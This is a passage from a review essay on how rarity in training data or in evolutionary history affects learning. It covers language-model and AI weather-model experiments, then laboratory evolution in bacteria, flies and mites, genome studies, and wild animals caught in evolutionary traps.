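White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested this with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They kept 67 kinds of grammatical contrast fixed and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with rarer ones. A typical word in the rarest set is about 160 times less frequent than one in the most common set. The rare words made all the sentences much less probable, but the accuracy of the seven models tested fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

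Some losses were much larger than that small average. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because one can readjust something but can't flounce it. A model can't work this out from a general rule; it has to have learned it about the verb "flounce". On one set of passive sentences of this kind, accuracy fell by 14 points on average. Accuracy mostly held steady on subject-verb agreement, which depends on endings that stay common however rare the rest of the word is. Some contrasts became easier. White and Arase suggest that this is because common words have misleading associations, as in "The man bags", where a reader may take "man bags" for a plural noun.

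Rare words can also make a test less reliable. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. In constructions where the models had declined, the speakers couldn't decide on a third of the pairs with the rarest words. When they did decide, they chose the intended sentence 88% of the time, compared with 98% for common words. When White and Arase counted only the pairs on which at least two speakers had chosen the intended sentence, the models' decline in these constructions shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2. More than a third of the apparent effect of rarity came from doubtful test sentences.

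A year earlier, *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) reported a much sharper decline. It tested 16 small models trained on either 10 million or 100 million words, and grouped the test words by how often each appeared in the training text. The tests of meaning swapped words between two sentences, such as the cat and the boat in a sentence about a cat sleeping on a mat and one about a boat sailing on the sea. Other tests swapped forms of the same word, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", or broke grammatical agreement.

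| Test | Fall in accuracy, 10 million words | Fall in accuracy, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 32 points | 29 points |
| Form of the word | 20 points | 17 points |
| Agreement | 13 points | 8 points |

The drops are measured from the most frequent words, which appeared more than 512 times in the models' training data, to the least frequent. The least frequent words in the meaning test appeared once in that data, and the least frequent forms in the other two tests never appeared in it.

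To check that a single occurrence contained enough information to learn a word's meaning, Algayres and colleagues replaced the rare word with an invented one, "blick", and gave a much larger model one training sentence that contained it. They kept a test item only if the larger model could then identify which new sentence used "blick" correctly.

The two studies' results conflict less than their headline numbers suggest, because "rare" means very different things in each. White and Arase took frequencies from general English. A typical word in their rarest set appears about once in 14 million words, which is still about 70,000 times in a trillion words, and large language models train on trillions. The rarest words in *LongTail-Swap* had a count of one or zero. In both studies, rarity hurts what a model has to learn about the particular word much more than it hurts rules that the word shares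 with others.

Algayres and colleagues also found that, among words with the same exposure count, models understood those from the 100-million-word collection better, although each such word made up only a tenth as large a share of the training text. This was probably because the models learned from the additional 90 million words about the contexts in which the rare words appeared. Gu's web text, by contrast, contained nothing about the invented people and only took up model capacity. Whether a small share does harm therefore depends on what the rest of the training text contains.

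### A construction missing from training

An experiment on a rare English construction gives the clearest evidence that models can learn a rare case from common ones. People usually say "five beautiful days", but "a beautiful five days" is also grammatical, even though "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found this construction 2,448 times in a training collection of 100 million words, in about 0.02% of its sentences. They trained some small language models on the full collection and others on a version without those sentences, repeating other sentences to keep the amount of text the same.

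A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase above all four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days". Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on text that included the construction passed 70% of the items, and models trained without it still passed 47%.

Misra and Mahowald suspected that the second group had learned from more common related constructions in which English also treats several things as a single amount, such as "a few days" or "six months is a long time". When they deleted these sentences too, the models assigned much lower scores to the unseen construction. Deleting a larger number of sentences at random lowered the scores less. Removing the related constructions mattered much less if the original construction stayed in the training text, so the models could learn it either from direct examples or from related constructions.

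In another version, the researchers replaced every example with an ungrammatical order, such as "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on this text saw thousands of examples of the invented order but passed only 37% of the items that tested it. Other models did better on the real construction without having seen any examples of it. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will learn a pattern unless one also knows how well the pattern fits the rest of what the model has learned.

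Misra and Mahowald also divided the 2,448 examples into two halves, one with many different adjectives, numerals and nouns and the other with the same few repeated. Models generally learned the construction better from the varied half. The researchers' search may have missed some examples in the text that was supposed to contain none. To see whether this mattered, they trained models on text with 300 stray examples of an ungrammatical substitute, and this barely affected the results.

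### Storms missing from training

For a weather model, the rare cases are often the dangerous ones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined FourCastNet, an AI model that uses the current state of the global atmosphere to predict its state six hours later, and repeats this step to make longer forecasts. They deleted every training sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest classes.

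Deleting the strong cyclones removed 25% of the training data, so the researchers also trained a control version with an equal amount removed at random and all the strong cyclones kept. They trained five models for each condition, starting from different random weights, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

The full and control versions forecast the storms' development fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. In forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, the pressure barely dropped below 980 hPa. If a storm was already stronger than anything in the training data when the forecast began, this version predicted that it would weaken. A forecaster relying on it would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm when a devastating one was coming, and would have had no sign that the forecast was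 wrong. Yet this version predicted the storms' paths about as well as the full version did, and the versions scored nearly the same on the usual measures of global accuracy.

The training data contained many storms with pressures below 988 hPa, because such lows are common outside the tropics, but these storms didn't help the model forecast Category 5 cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water, while storms at higher latitudes depend on contrasts between warm and cold air, and the relationship between wind and pressure differs between the two. A Category 5 cyclone's pressure was within the training distribution, but the features that determine how it develops were not.

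Training on strong cyclones from other oceans helped the model. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data only for the Western Pacific, the model still forecast that Category 5 storms there would intensify, and for three of the 13 storms it did about as well as the full version. The model also still worked when they removed strong cyclones only from the North Atlantic. This transfer between oceans surprised them because the model's inputs implicitly contain the location. The remaining gap from the full version may simply reflect the smaller total number of strong cyclones in training.

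The same group also tested three AI weather models on a real storm. In April 2024, about 60 mm of rain fell on the Dubai area in 12 hours, nearly twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the models' training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had brought as much rain or more, and the researchers suspected that the models had learned from those.

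To find out, they trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never brought more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly. This fits their explanation, but besides removing evidence of heavier rain, the cap supplied false evidence that such storms never bring it. A model might learn that falsehood regardless of where its original skill came from. The deletion experiment with FourCastNet doesn't have this weakness.

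Rarity didn't explain all the errors. For five of the heaviest rainstorms in the test years, which brought 90 mm or more, GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm. The third model, FuXi, forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The event was equally rare for FuXi in both cases, but its longer forecasts blurred fine detail, such as the narrow bands in which heavy rain falls. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns more easily than fine ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. The usual scoring makes the blurring worse because it counts a sharp band of rain in slightly the wrong place as two errors, one where the rain should have been and one where it shouldn't, so a blurred forecast is safer. More examples of extreme storms wouldn't necessarily fix the problem.

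AI models can forecast cyclones well when their training data includes strong cyclones, which the deletion experiment removed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three recent models on 178 cyclones and found that the operational ones outperformed a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than across the globe as a whole. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database and forecasts intensity better than specialized regional models do. The database added a new kind of information as well as more cyclones, so the model's success can't be attributed to the extra cyclones alone.

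### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places away in the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "goat" into "tbng", and a shift of two turns it into "iqcv". The procedure is the same, but a shift of 13 is common on internet forums, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, while a shift of two is rare.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) used this contrast to test GPT-4 and one other language model. The prompt named the shift and gave an example. Both models decoded the common cipher, a shift of 13, significantly better than the rare one. Counting along the alphabet takes more steps for a shift of 13, so if the number of steps had determined accuracy, the models should have done better on the rare cipher.

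The match isn't perfect, however. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, shifting by 13 gives the same result in either direction, which may help a model regardless of how common the cipher is. GPT-4 also did better with shifts of one and three than with 13, although 13 was by far the most common in the web text that the researchers searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mixture. They also could not retrain the models with other frequencies, so the comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the deletion experiments.

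*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested models that wrote out intermediate steps before answering. It separated the frequency of a shift from the number of steps the shift requires, and concluded that memorization, error-prone reasoning, and the probability of the correct answer as a piece of text all contributed to performance. Difficulty and rarity therefore both affected performance on the same task. Both studies predate models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, so the size of the effect in 2023 is no guide to its size today.

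### How skewed data can help

A language model can use information stored in its weights during training or information given in the prompt. Learning from the prompt is called in-context learning. Chan (2022) found in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that this ability emerged when the training data contained many rare classes and when items came in bursts instead of being spread evenly over time.

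An unusual surname in a novel has both properties. It is rare in the language as a whole, so storing facts about it in the weights helps little. But once it has appeared in the book, it will probably appear again soon, and a model that can use the earlier pages predicts the later ones better. Training on many such cases rewards a general ability to use information from earlier in the text.

In Chan's experiments, the two ways of learning could compete, but a single model managed both when its data followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are common and many are rare. The model could store the common items and look up the rare ones. Transformers developed in-context learning from such data, but recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, did not.

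If so, a model may handle a rare case well when given the missing information at the time of use. Algayres and colleagues tested this by placing a training sentence that contained the rare word before each test sentence. Accuracy on the meaning test rose by about five points on average for words that had appeared fewer than eight times in training, but it fell for more common words.

### How much exposure reinforcement learning needs

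Developers usually train a language model on text first, which they call pre-training, and then improve it by reinforcement learning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested whether intensive reinforcement learning can make up for what pre-training left out, using arithmetic word problems and models of 100 million parameters.

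The same arithmetic can appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The pre-training text used one setting for problems with two to 20 operations and a second setting only for the simplest problems, which had two. The researchers varied how much of the text consisted of problems in the second setting. Reinforcement learning then used 200,000 problems of all lengths, split evenly between the two settings.

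When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training text, the models failed to carry their skill over to it, despite the 100,000 practice problems. When it made up 1%, they improved greatly, even on problems with 20 operations. The score was the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

A model that always fails in a setting receives no reward there, so reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit for difficulty. Reinforcement learning extended the models' abilities when the problems were slightly harder than those in pre-training but still easy enough for the models to solve occasionally.

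Even 0.1% of the pre-training text was about 10 million tokens, so the models that failed had been trained on many examples of the second setting. But every run used the same total amount of text, so the number of examples and their share of the text rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Gu's long training runs could, because they increased the number of examples while keeping their share fixed.

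## Laboratory evolution and comparisons of genomes

Researchers can, in effect, retrain bacteria, viruses, flies and mites on chosen conditions because these organisms evolve quickly. They divide one ancestral stock into several populations, set how often each population meets each condition, and compare the descendants with the ancestors or with one another. Bacteria are especially convenient because they survive freezing, so a researcher can thaw the ancestors decades later and grow them beside their descendants. If disuse makes abilities decay, populations that never meet a condition should get worse at handling it, while populations that often meet it should not.

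### Twelve populations on glucose

Richard Lenski began the best-known of these experiments in 1988 with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, the only food in it that the ancestor could use. The bacteria go through about 6.6 generations between transfers. The ancestor could also digest many other foods, but the laboratory never supplies them.

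In 2000 Vaughn Cooper and Lenski reported how the populations performed on 95 foods over the first 20,000 generations, using a dye that registers how strongly cells respire. Many populations had become worse on the same foods. Two processes could explain this:

- Mutation accumulation: a mutation that damages an unused ability does no harm on glucose, so it can spread by chance.
- Antagonistic pleiotropy: a mutation that improves growth on glucose also impairs growth on another food, and selection spreads it for the sake of the first effect.

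The cause affects whether bacteria keep an ability they rarely use. Occasional use of the other food might preserve the ability without reducing fitness on glucose if the loss comes from harmless damage. With a trade-off, however, the other food has to be common enough to outweigh what the bacteria gain on glucose by losing the ability.

Trade-offs should appear early, while a population is adapting fastest, and should recur across populations that acquire similar helpful mutations. Chance damage should instead build up steadily and differ between populations. It should build up faster in "mutators", populations in which broken DNA repair has raised the mutation rate up to about 100-fold.

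*The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) explains why the 2000 study attributed the losses to trade-offs. The losses occurred early and in parallel across populations, and the mutator populations were not significantly worse than the others. At the normal rate of about one mutation per thousand copies of the genome, only about 20 harmless mutations should have spread through a population by chance in 20,000 generations. So few mutations could hardly have damaged the same abilities repeatedly.

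### A better measurement

The dye proved misleading. Leiby and Marx (2014) repeated the test in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*. The dye showed a decline even on glucose, where the bacteria's competitive fitness had risen by about 70%. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, it registered respiration although the bacteria did not grow.

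Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth rates directly. At generation 20,000, the evolved bacteria grew faster than the ancestor in 165 comparisons and more slowly in 99. At generation 50,000, they grew faster in 119 and more slowly in 167. Almost all of the change came from the mutators, whose number had increased in the meantime.

| Slower growth than the ancestor | Generation 20,000 | Generation 50,000 |
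|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate | 58 of 176 comparisons (33%) | 52 of 132 (39%) |
| Mutators | 41 of 88 (47%) | 115 of 154 (75%) |

Mutation accumulation would produce this pattern. So might the side effects of helpful mutations, if mutators acquire those faster too, but a further test found signs of random damage. One mutator population had 513 protein-altering mutations by generation 40,000. Random mutations tend to make proteins less stable, and unstable proteins often work better at lower temperatures. When Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37 °C to 30 °C, the mutators from generation 50,000 regained growth in 35 of the 61 cases where they had lost it completely, while the other strains regained it in 6 of 23. Mutators from generation 20,000 showed no special benefit from cooling, so broken DNA repair was not enough to cause the temperature sensitivity.

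Two of the seven mutator strains tested at generation 50,000 did not show the general decline. One came from a population that had become a mutator late. The other came from a lineage that feeds on the remains of dead cells and so still used foods other than glucose. Even the ordinary populations had more kinds of food than the laboratory supplied, because *E. coli* excretes acetate. Growth on acetate showed the strongest and most widespread improvement by generation 20,000.

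Some of the losses do look like trade-offs. For example, all the populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on. Cooper concludes that both processes shaped the populations. The surest way to tell them apart is to put a single mutation into the ancestor and measure how it affects growth on glucose and on the other food. Under either process, it is hard to predict which abilities a population will lose first. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* (2016) explains why both should do more harm to growth on foods that need a different metabolic pathway from the one in use, but Leiby and Marx found no relation between a food's metabolic similarity to glucose and how growth on it had changed.

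An unused ability can also last. In most *E. coli* populations, a few cells temporarily stop growing, which lets them survive antibiotics. This is called persistence. *Evolution of Bacterial Persistence to Antibiotics during a 50,000-Generation Experiment* (2022) measured it in Lenski's populations, which have not been exposed to antibiotics during the experiment. Eleven of the 12 had kept their level of persistence. Half of the populations are now mutators, so at least five of the mutator populations must have kept it. Persistence may depend on genes that the bacteria also need to grow on glucose, which would protect it as Wang and DuBose's model of shared traits describes.

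### Setting the frequency of a second condition

Lenski's bacteria never receive the other foods, so these foods are out of distribution for them rather than rare. In *Host Mixing and Disease Emergence*, Benmayor, Hodgson and colleagues (2009) varied the frequency of a condition by growing a virus on different mixtures of its original host bacteria and a strain that had evolved resistance to the virus. The original host made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the mixture, with six populations at each level. Every 48 hours, the researchers moved 1% of the viruses to fresh bacteria in the starting proportions.

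After ten transfers, viruses that could infect the resistant strain had evolved only where the original hosts were 0.1% or 1% of the bacteria. In those conditions, they appeared in every population and made up about half of the viruses. With no original hosts, the virus died out by the fourth transfer. At 0.01% it survived, but so few viruses reproduced that the necessary mutations probably never arose.

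The failure at higher levels is more surprising. Where the original host made up 10% of the mixture, nine out of ten bacteria were resistant at the start of each round, yet the researchers found no virus that could infect the resistant ones. This was because mutants that could infect the resistant strain reproduced much more slowly in the original host than ordinary viruses did, so they were outcompeted wherever original hosts were plentiful enough. A very common situation can therefore have little influence on an agent if the agent gains nothing there at first and success elsewhere is worth more.

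By the end, 78% of the tested viruses that could infect the resistant strain could no longer infect the original host, which had made up at most 1% of the bacteria. These specialists grew better on the resistant strain than viruses that could infect both, so the trade-off also applied in the other direction. The specialists lost the ability to infect the original host within 20 days, while chance damage took decades to become clear in Lenski's bacteria.

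Abilities can evolve much faster than they decay. *Frequency of antibiotic application drives rapid evolutionary adaptation of Escherichia coli persistence* (Van den Bergh, Michiels and colleagues, 2016) reports that when bacteria were exposed to antibiotics at different intervals, their persistence quickly adapted to the frequency of treatment. Under conditions resembling once-daily doses, single mutations raised the share of cells that tolerated the drug to between 20% and 100%. Without the drug, persistence declined slowly and only partly. The 2022 study of Lenski's populations attributes the slow decline to the fact that keeping a few dormant cells reduces fitness only slightly.

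Populations also need more exposure to adapt to some conditions than to others. In *Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change during evolution* (2021), about 20% of a yeast population had adapted to an antifungal drug after 48 generations, while about 15% had adapted to a diet of glycerol and ethanol after 144 generations. A population that spent equal time in both conditions would probably be less well adapted to the diet, even though neither condition was rare.

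### Flies on cadmium and salt

Huang and Agrawal (2016), in *Experimental Evolution of Gene Expression and Plasticity in Alternative Selective Regimes*, kept 20 populations of fruit flies for about 130 generations. Five lived on food with added cadmium, a toxic metal, and five on food with added salt. Another five switched between the two foods every generation. In the last five, half the larvae grew up on each food and the adults then mixed. All 20 descended from a cross between cadmium-adapted and salt-adapted flies, so each population began with gene variants suited to each food.

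The researchers then put young larvae from every population on each food for 12 hours and measured their gene activity. On cadmium, larvae from the salt-only populations showed a strongly abnormal pattern. In one set of genes, they responded much like flies whose ancestors had never been exposed to either diet. Larvae from the mixed populations did not show this abnormal pattern, although cadmium made up only half of their ancestors' exposure.

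The salt-only flies had probably lost an adaptation to cadmium that their ancestors had. New mutations are unlikely to be the reason. If mutation breaks one gene copy in 100,000 per generation, it breaks only about 0.13% of copies in 130 generations. More likely, the gene variants that helped on cadmium became rarer, either by drift or because they were harmful on salt, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

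Flies from the mixed populations had also evolved to adjust their gene activity to the food. Huang and Agrawal identified 109 genes whose activity had differed between the cadmium-adapted and salt-adapted ancestors, each on its own diet. When the food changed, the mixed populations changed the activity of these genes in the expected direction, but the other populations did not. The researchers also expected the mixed populations to respond less to a change of food in a second set of genes, but this prediction failed. The study measured gene activity rather than survival, and each food made up none, half or all of a population's diet, so it provides little evidence about rare conditions.

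Cadmium is a poison, so stress rather than unfamiliarity might explain some of the abnormal gene activity. In *Purifying selection causes genetic canalization of gene expression*, Jakšić, Mallard and colleagues (2016) studied a case where the rare condition was the easier one. Laboratories had kept two fruit fly strains in crowded conditions for more than 80 years. The strains' gene activity differed more when the larvae had plenty of room than under crowding. If stress caused the differences, the crowded larvae should have shown the larger ones. Jakšić and colleagues conclude that selection had removed variants that disturbed gene activity under crowding, but had probably spared those that acted only in the less familiar, uncrowded condition. They compared only two strains, however, and a difference in gene activity is not necessarily harmful.

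### Mites that kept choosing cucumber

A preference can outlast the conditions that made it useful even when animals act on it in every generation. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) used spider mites, which are tiny plant pests, from a stock living on tomato plants. In each generation, they placed 100 females from each of 12 populations on a strip between a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf. After 24 hours, they kept only the mites on tomato in four populations, kept only those on cucumber in another four, and alternated between the two in the remaining four. All the selected mites then bred on tomato.

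The mites preferred cucumber at the start and still did after ten generations, even in the populations where only mites that chose tomato had reproduced. By then they had adapted to tomato and reproduced better on it than on cucumber. Their preference had become an evolutionary trap, a once useful response to a cue that becomes harmful after conditions change. This trap arose without any change in the plants, because the mites' ability to live on tomato evolved while their preference did not.

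Too little exposure is a poor explanation for this failure, because the mites faced the choice in every generation, and in four populations a female that chose cucumber left no descendants. The 100 mites that founded the experimental population may have had too little heritable variation in plant preference for selection to change it, and ten generations may have been too few. Mortier and Bonte found that the plant a mite grew up on also influenced its choice, so the strength of the trap depends partly on experience.

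### Traces of weak selection in genomes

Nobody knows how often the ancestors of a wild plant experienced each condition. But most mutations that change a protein are harmful, so a gene under weak selection should accumulate more of them. Biologists can count these mutations by comparing the genomes of members of one species or of related species.

Roberts and Josephs (2023), in *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression*, combined data on gene activity from 306 studies of thale cress, a small plant that many laboratories use. The studies covered more than 200 treatments, such as cold, drought and infection. Each gene received a score for how specific its activity was:

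τ = Σ(1 − xᵢ/x_max)/(N − 1)

Here xᵢ is the gene's average activity in treatment i, x_max is its highest average in any treatment, and N is the number of treatments. A gene that is equally active in all treatments scores 0, and one that is active in only one treatment scores 1.

Among genes in leaves, the most specific quarter had more than twice as many protein-altering differences per site as the least specific quarter, both within the species (0.0032 against 0.0014) and in comparison with a related species (0.061 against 0.025). Measures of selection in favour of new variants were much less closely related to specificity. The extra differences therefore seem to come mainly from weaker removal of harmful mutations, as Van Dyken and Wade's model predicts.

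The relation is weak, though. After adjusting for other influences, such as gene length, overall activity and differences between laboratories, the researchers found correlations of 0.13 between species and 0.16 within the species. Specificity accounts for less than 3% of the remaining variation. In a smaller analysis of the five treatments with data on every type of tissue, the correlation mostly disappeared outside flowers and fruit, perhaps because five treatments are too few to measure specificity well. Specificity in the laboratory also does not reliably indicate rarity in nature, since a gene that works only in the cold may be essential every winter.

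*Cis-regulatory evolution spotlights species differences in the adaptive potential of gene expression* (2021) found a different result in a related plant. Genes whose response to stress had changed during evolution were under stronger constraint than genes that did not respond to stress. The study measured constraint by the ratio of protein-altering to silent differences. The comparison genes had fewer silent differences, which raises their ratio and may make them look less constrained than they are. The two studies also address different questions, since a gene that becomes more active under stress may still have an important function the rest of the time.

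### Genes for only one form of a species

In some species, individuals develop into distinct forms that use different genes. In many horned beetle species, large males grow horns and fight over females, while small males stay hornless and sneak past their rivals. *Epigenetic Mechanisms Underlying Developmental Plasticity in Horned Beetles* (Valena and Moczek, 2012) reviews evidence that genes used mainly by one of these forms are more divergent than genes that both share. According to *Transcriptome analyses of primitively eusocial wasps reveal novel insights into the evolution* (2013), genes more active in either queens or workers also evolve fast in honeybees and fire ants.

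Rarity can't fully explain the insect results, because workers greatly outnumber queens. *Neutral and adaptive explanations for an association between caste-biased gene expression* (2014) points to another reason selection on worker genes is weak. These genes affect the next generation only indirectly, through the queen, so the strength of selection depends on how closely the workers are related to her.

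The order of events is also uncertain, because a gene may have evolved fast before it became specific to one form or condition. If selection on a gene is weak, a mutation that silences it in one form may do little harm and can spread by chance. The gene would then be form-specific because selection on it was weak, rather than the reverse. Roberts and Josephs accept that this could explain some of their results. *Convergent eusocial evolution is based on a shared reproductive groundplan* (2019), which compares ants with honeybees, finds that genes that already varied in activity may have taken on roles in the castes, or that loosely controlled genes may have drifted into those roles. Its data fit both explanations.

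The wasp study offers some evidence against the idea that fast evolution always precedes caste-specific use. In the paper wasp it examined, workers can still become queens, and the genes that differ in activity between the two do not evolve unusually fast. If caste differences generally arose in genes that were already evolving fast, the wasp's genes should be evolving fast too. Selection may instead weaken later, once workers lose the chance to reproduce. However, this is only one species, and it differs from honeybees in many other ways. A stronger test would measure how fast the same genes evolve in related species where every individual still uses them. If they evolve just as fast there, restricted use is not the cause. In Lenski's experiment the order is clear, because the disuse began on a known date and the researchers could observe the damage that followed.

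## Animals in rare and new conditions in the wild

Biologists seldom know how often a wild animal's ancestors met a given situation, but they often know when people built a road or introduced cats to a place that had none. Such changes leave animals in conditions unlike those in which they evolved. Some animals then make fatal mistakes, while others have defences that still work tens of thousands of years after their enemies disappeared.

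### Old cues in changed surroundings

The spider mites that kept choosing cucumber were in a small evolutionary trap. Such traps usually arise when environmental change breaks the link between a cue and the good outcome it used to predict. As *Rapid environmental change in games* (Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) describes, researchers usually model this by tuning a rule that links cues to behaviour until it suits the old environment, then calculating how well the same rule does in the new one.

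More than 300 species of aquatic insects, including mayflies and dragonflies, are attracted to polarized light when they look for water. Sunlight vibrates in all directions, but smooth water polarizes the light it reflects, making it vibrate mostly horizontally. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* (Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) reports that natural water polarizes 30% to 70% of the light it reflects, while artificial surfaces such as asphalt, dark cars and solar panels commonly polarize 80% to 99%. An insect that prefers the most strongly polarized light will therefore choose a dark car over a pond. The preference did little harm while water was the most polarizing surface around, so there was no selection for an upper limit.

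Eggs that insects lay on roads and buildings die, as *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* notes, and the adults may die too. *Pollution impacts on water bugs (Nepomorpha, Gerromorpha)* cites an estimate that a ton of aquatic insects can die in one summer day on 10 hectares of black plastic sheeting, or about 10 grams per square metre. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports that horseflies and mayflies almost stopped landing on solar panels when the panels had a cover with the fine texture of rose petals, which reduces the polarized reflection. This result supports the view that the reflected light attracts the insects.

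Mayflies' attraction to strongly polarizing surfaces without water differs from the neglect of a rare danger such as an anglerfish's lure. Every generation of mayflies has to find water, and selection has made them good at it. More experience of ponds would only strengthen the attraction. Their ancestors never met such surfaces without water, but where these are now common, selection against the attraction could be strong, provided some mayflies inherit a weaker attraction.

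Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues looked for signs of such selection at four places in western Mexico, where satellite images showed between 0 and 257 cars. They set out green trays and steel-lined trays beside natural water at 20 sites, and filled some with water and left others dry. Wet or dry, the green trays polarized up to about 80% of the visible light they reflected and the steel-lined ones about 20%, so the researchers could tell attraction to polarization from attraction to water. Some species preferred the polarizing trays, but others preferred water or a colour, and most of the species present were not drawn to the traps. Behaviour differed little between places with many cars and those with few.

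Selection may have been weak, or the insects may already have been using other cues that protected them. The comparison covers only four places, and 130 of the 136 insects were males, so it provides little evidence about where females lay their eggs.

### When learning falls into the same trap

An animal that learns from its mistakes can still end up in poor habitat if its way of learning suits an environment that has since changed. Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive*, studied red-necked grebes, diving birds that nest on carp ponds in eastern Poland. Some ponds hold newly hatched carp, which are tiny in spring but provide plenty of food for chicks by early summer. Others hold year-old carp, a few of which are small enough for an adult grebe to eat in spring. By the time the chicks hatch, the older carp are too big for them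 to eat and have left fewer insects and amphibians. Grebes showed little or no preference between the two kinds of pond, and many broods died on the ponds with older carp.

The birds did respond to failure. After a season on a bad pond, they moved to another pond in 33 of 40 cases, compared with 12 of 53 after a season on a good one. Of the 33 new ponds, 25 had been good the year before. Kloskowski saw 16 birds from bad ponds visit other ponds during or just after the breeding season. When they came back the next year, 13 of them nested on a pond they had visited.

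But fish farmers often change the stock between years. If a fraction c of the ponds switch type, a pond that was good last year is still good with probability

1 − c

When c is 0.2, choosing one of last year's good ponds works 80% of the time. When c is above 0.5, it works less often than choosing at random, since about half of the ponds were good in an average year. In the study area, c ranged from 0.2 to 1, depending on the site and year. Grebes chose a pond every year, so too little exposure to the choice can't explain their mistakes. They relied on last year's information, which is useful in natural waters that change slowly.

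Learning also requires an animal to survive its first mistake. Greggor, Clayton and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative cognition for conservationists*, compare Australian predators that mistake the poisonous cane toad, an introduced species, for ordinary prey. Tiny marsupials called planigales can learn to avoid toads after swallowing a nonlethal dose of poison. Northern quolls can learn too, but they attack large toads and die in the first encounter. Conservationists gave captive quolls small dead toads coated with a drug that causes nausea, and the trained quolls avoided live toads after release.

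Plastic waste is another widely cited trap. It often resembles prey in colour, shape and movement, and Greggor and colleagues report that fish, turtles, seabirds and marine mammals die after eating it. Animals may also swallow plastic by accident with their food, so the resemblance does not prove that most of these deaths result from animals mistaking it for prey.

### Prey that meet a new predator

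Australian mammals first encountered cats and foxes after European settlement. *Predator exposure improves anti-predator responses in a threatened mammal* (West, Letnic and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways prey can fail against an introduced predator. They may not recognize it as a threat, they may recognize it but respond badly, or the predator may be too good a hunter for recognition alone to save them.

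Biologists have combined many experiments to find out whether prey respond less to introduced predators than to native ones. They express each response as an effect size:

g = (response to predator − response to control) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals in the same group vary. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is usually considered small and 0.8 large. *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (Wallach, Ramp and colleagues, 2022) analysed 134 experiments on how 36 species of small mammals respond to the scent of predators such as cats and foxes. *Evidence of weaker phenotypic plasticity by prey to novel cues* (Hollander and Bourdeau, 2016) combined 274 tests on shellfish. Many shellfish grow thicker shells when the water contains chemical signs of a predator.

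| Prey | Effect of native predators | Effect of introduced predators |
|---|---|---|
| Small mammals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All shellfish | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| Bivalves, such as mussels | 1.70 | 0.54 |
| Marine snails | 0.78 | 0.17 |

The small mammals were equally wary of native and introduced predators, whereas the shellfish responded about four times as strongly to native ones. Most of the shellfish tests measured shells, and the few that measured behaviour found no clear difference. One species of crab accounted for 81% of the tests with introduced predators, so the shellfish result largely reflects responses to that crab.

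Wallach and colleagues included only wild animals born where the predator already lived, so the mammal result does not mean that the first mammals to meet a cat knew what to do. The animals studied descended from survivors and could also have learned from their own encounters. Their wariness was unrelated to how many years or generations had passed since the predator arrived, which suggests that any adjustment happened before researchers measured it. An earlier analysis had estimated that naivety takes about 200 generations to disappear, but Wallach and colleagues point out that it mixed experienced prey with inexperienced prey.

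Some apparent naivety may also result from how researchers measure it. In one experiment, Australian bush rats entered fox-scented traps as readily as clean ones. *Are single odorous components of a predator sufficient to elicit defensive behaviors* suggests that the rats may have been startled and fled into the traps, in which case they had noticed the danger.

### Tame animals on islands

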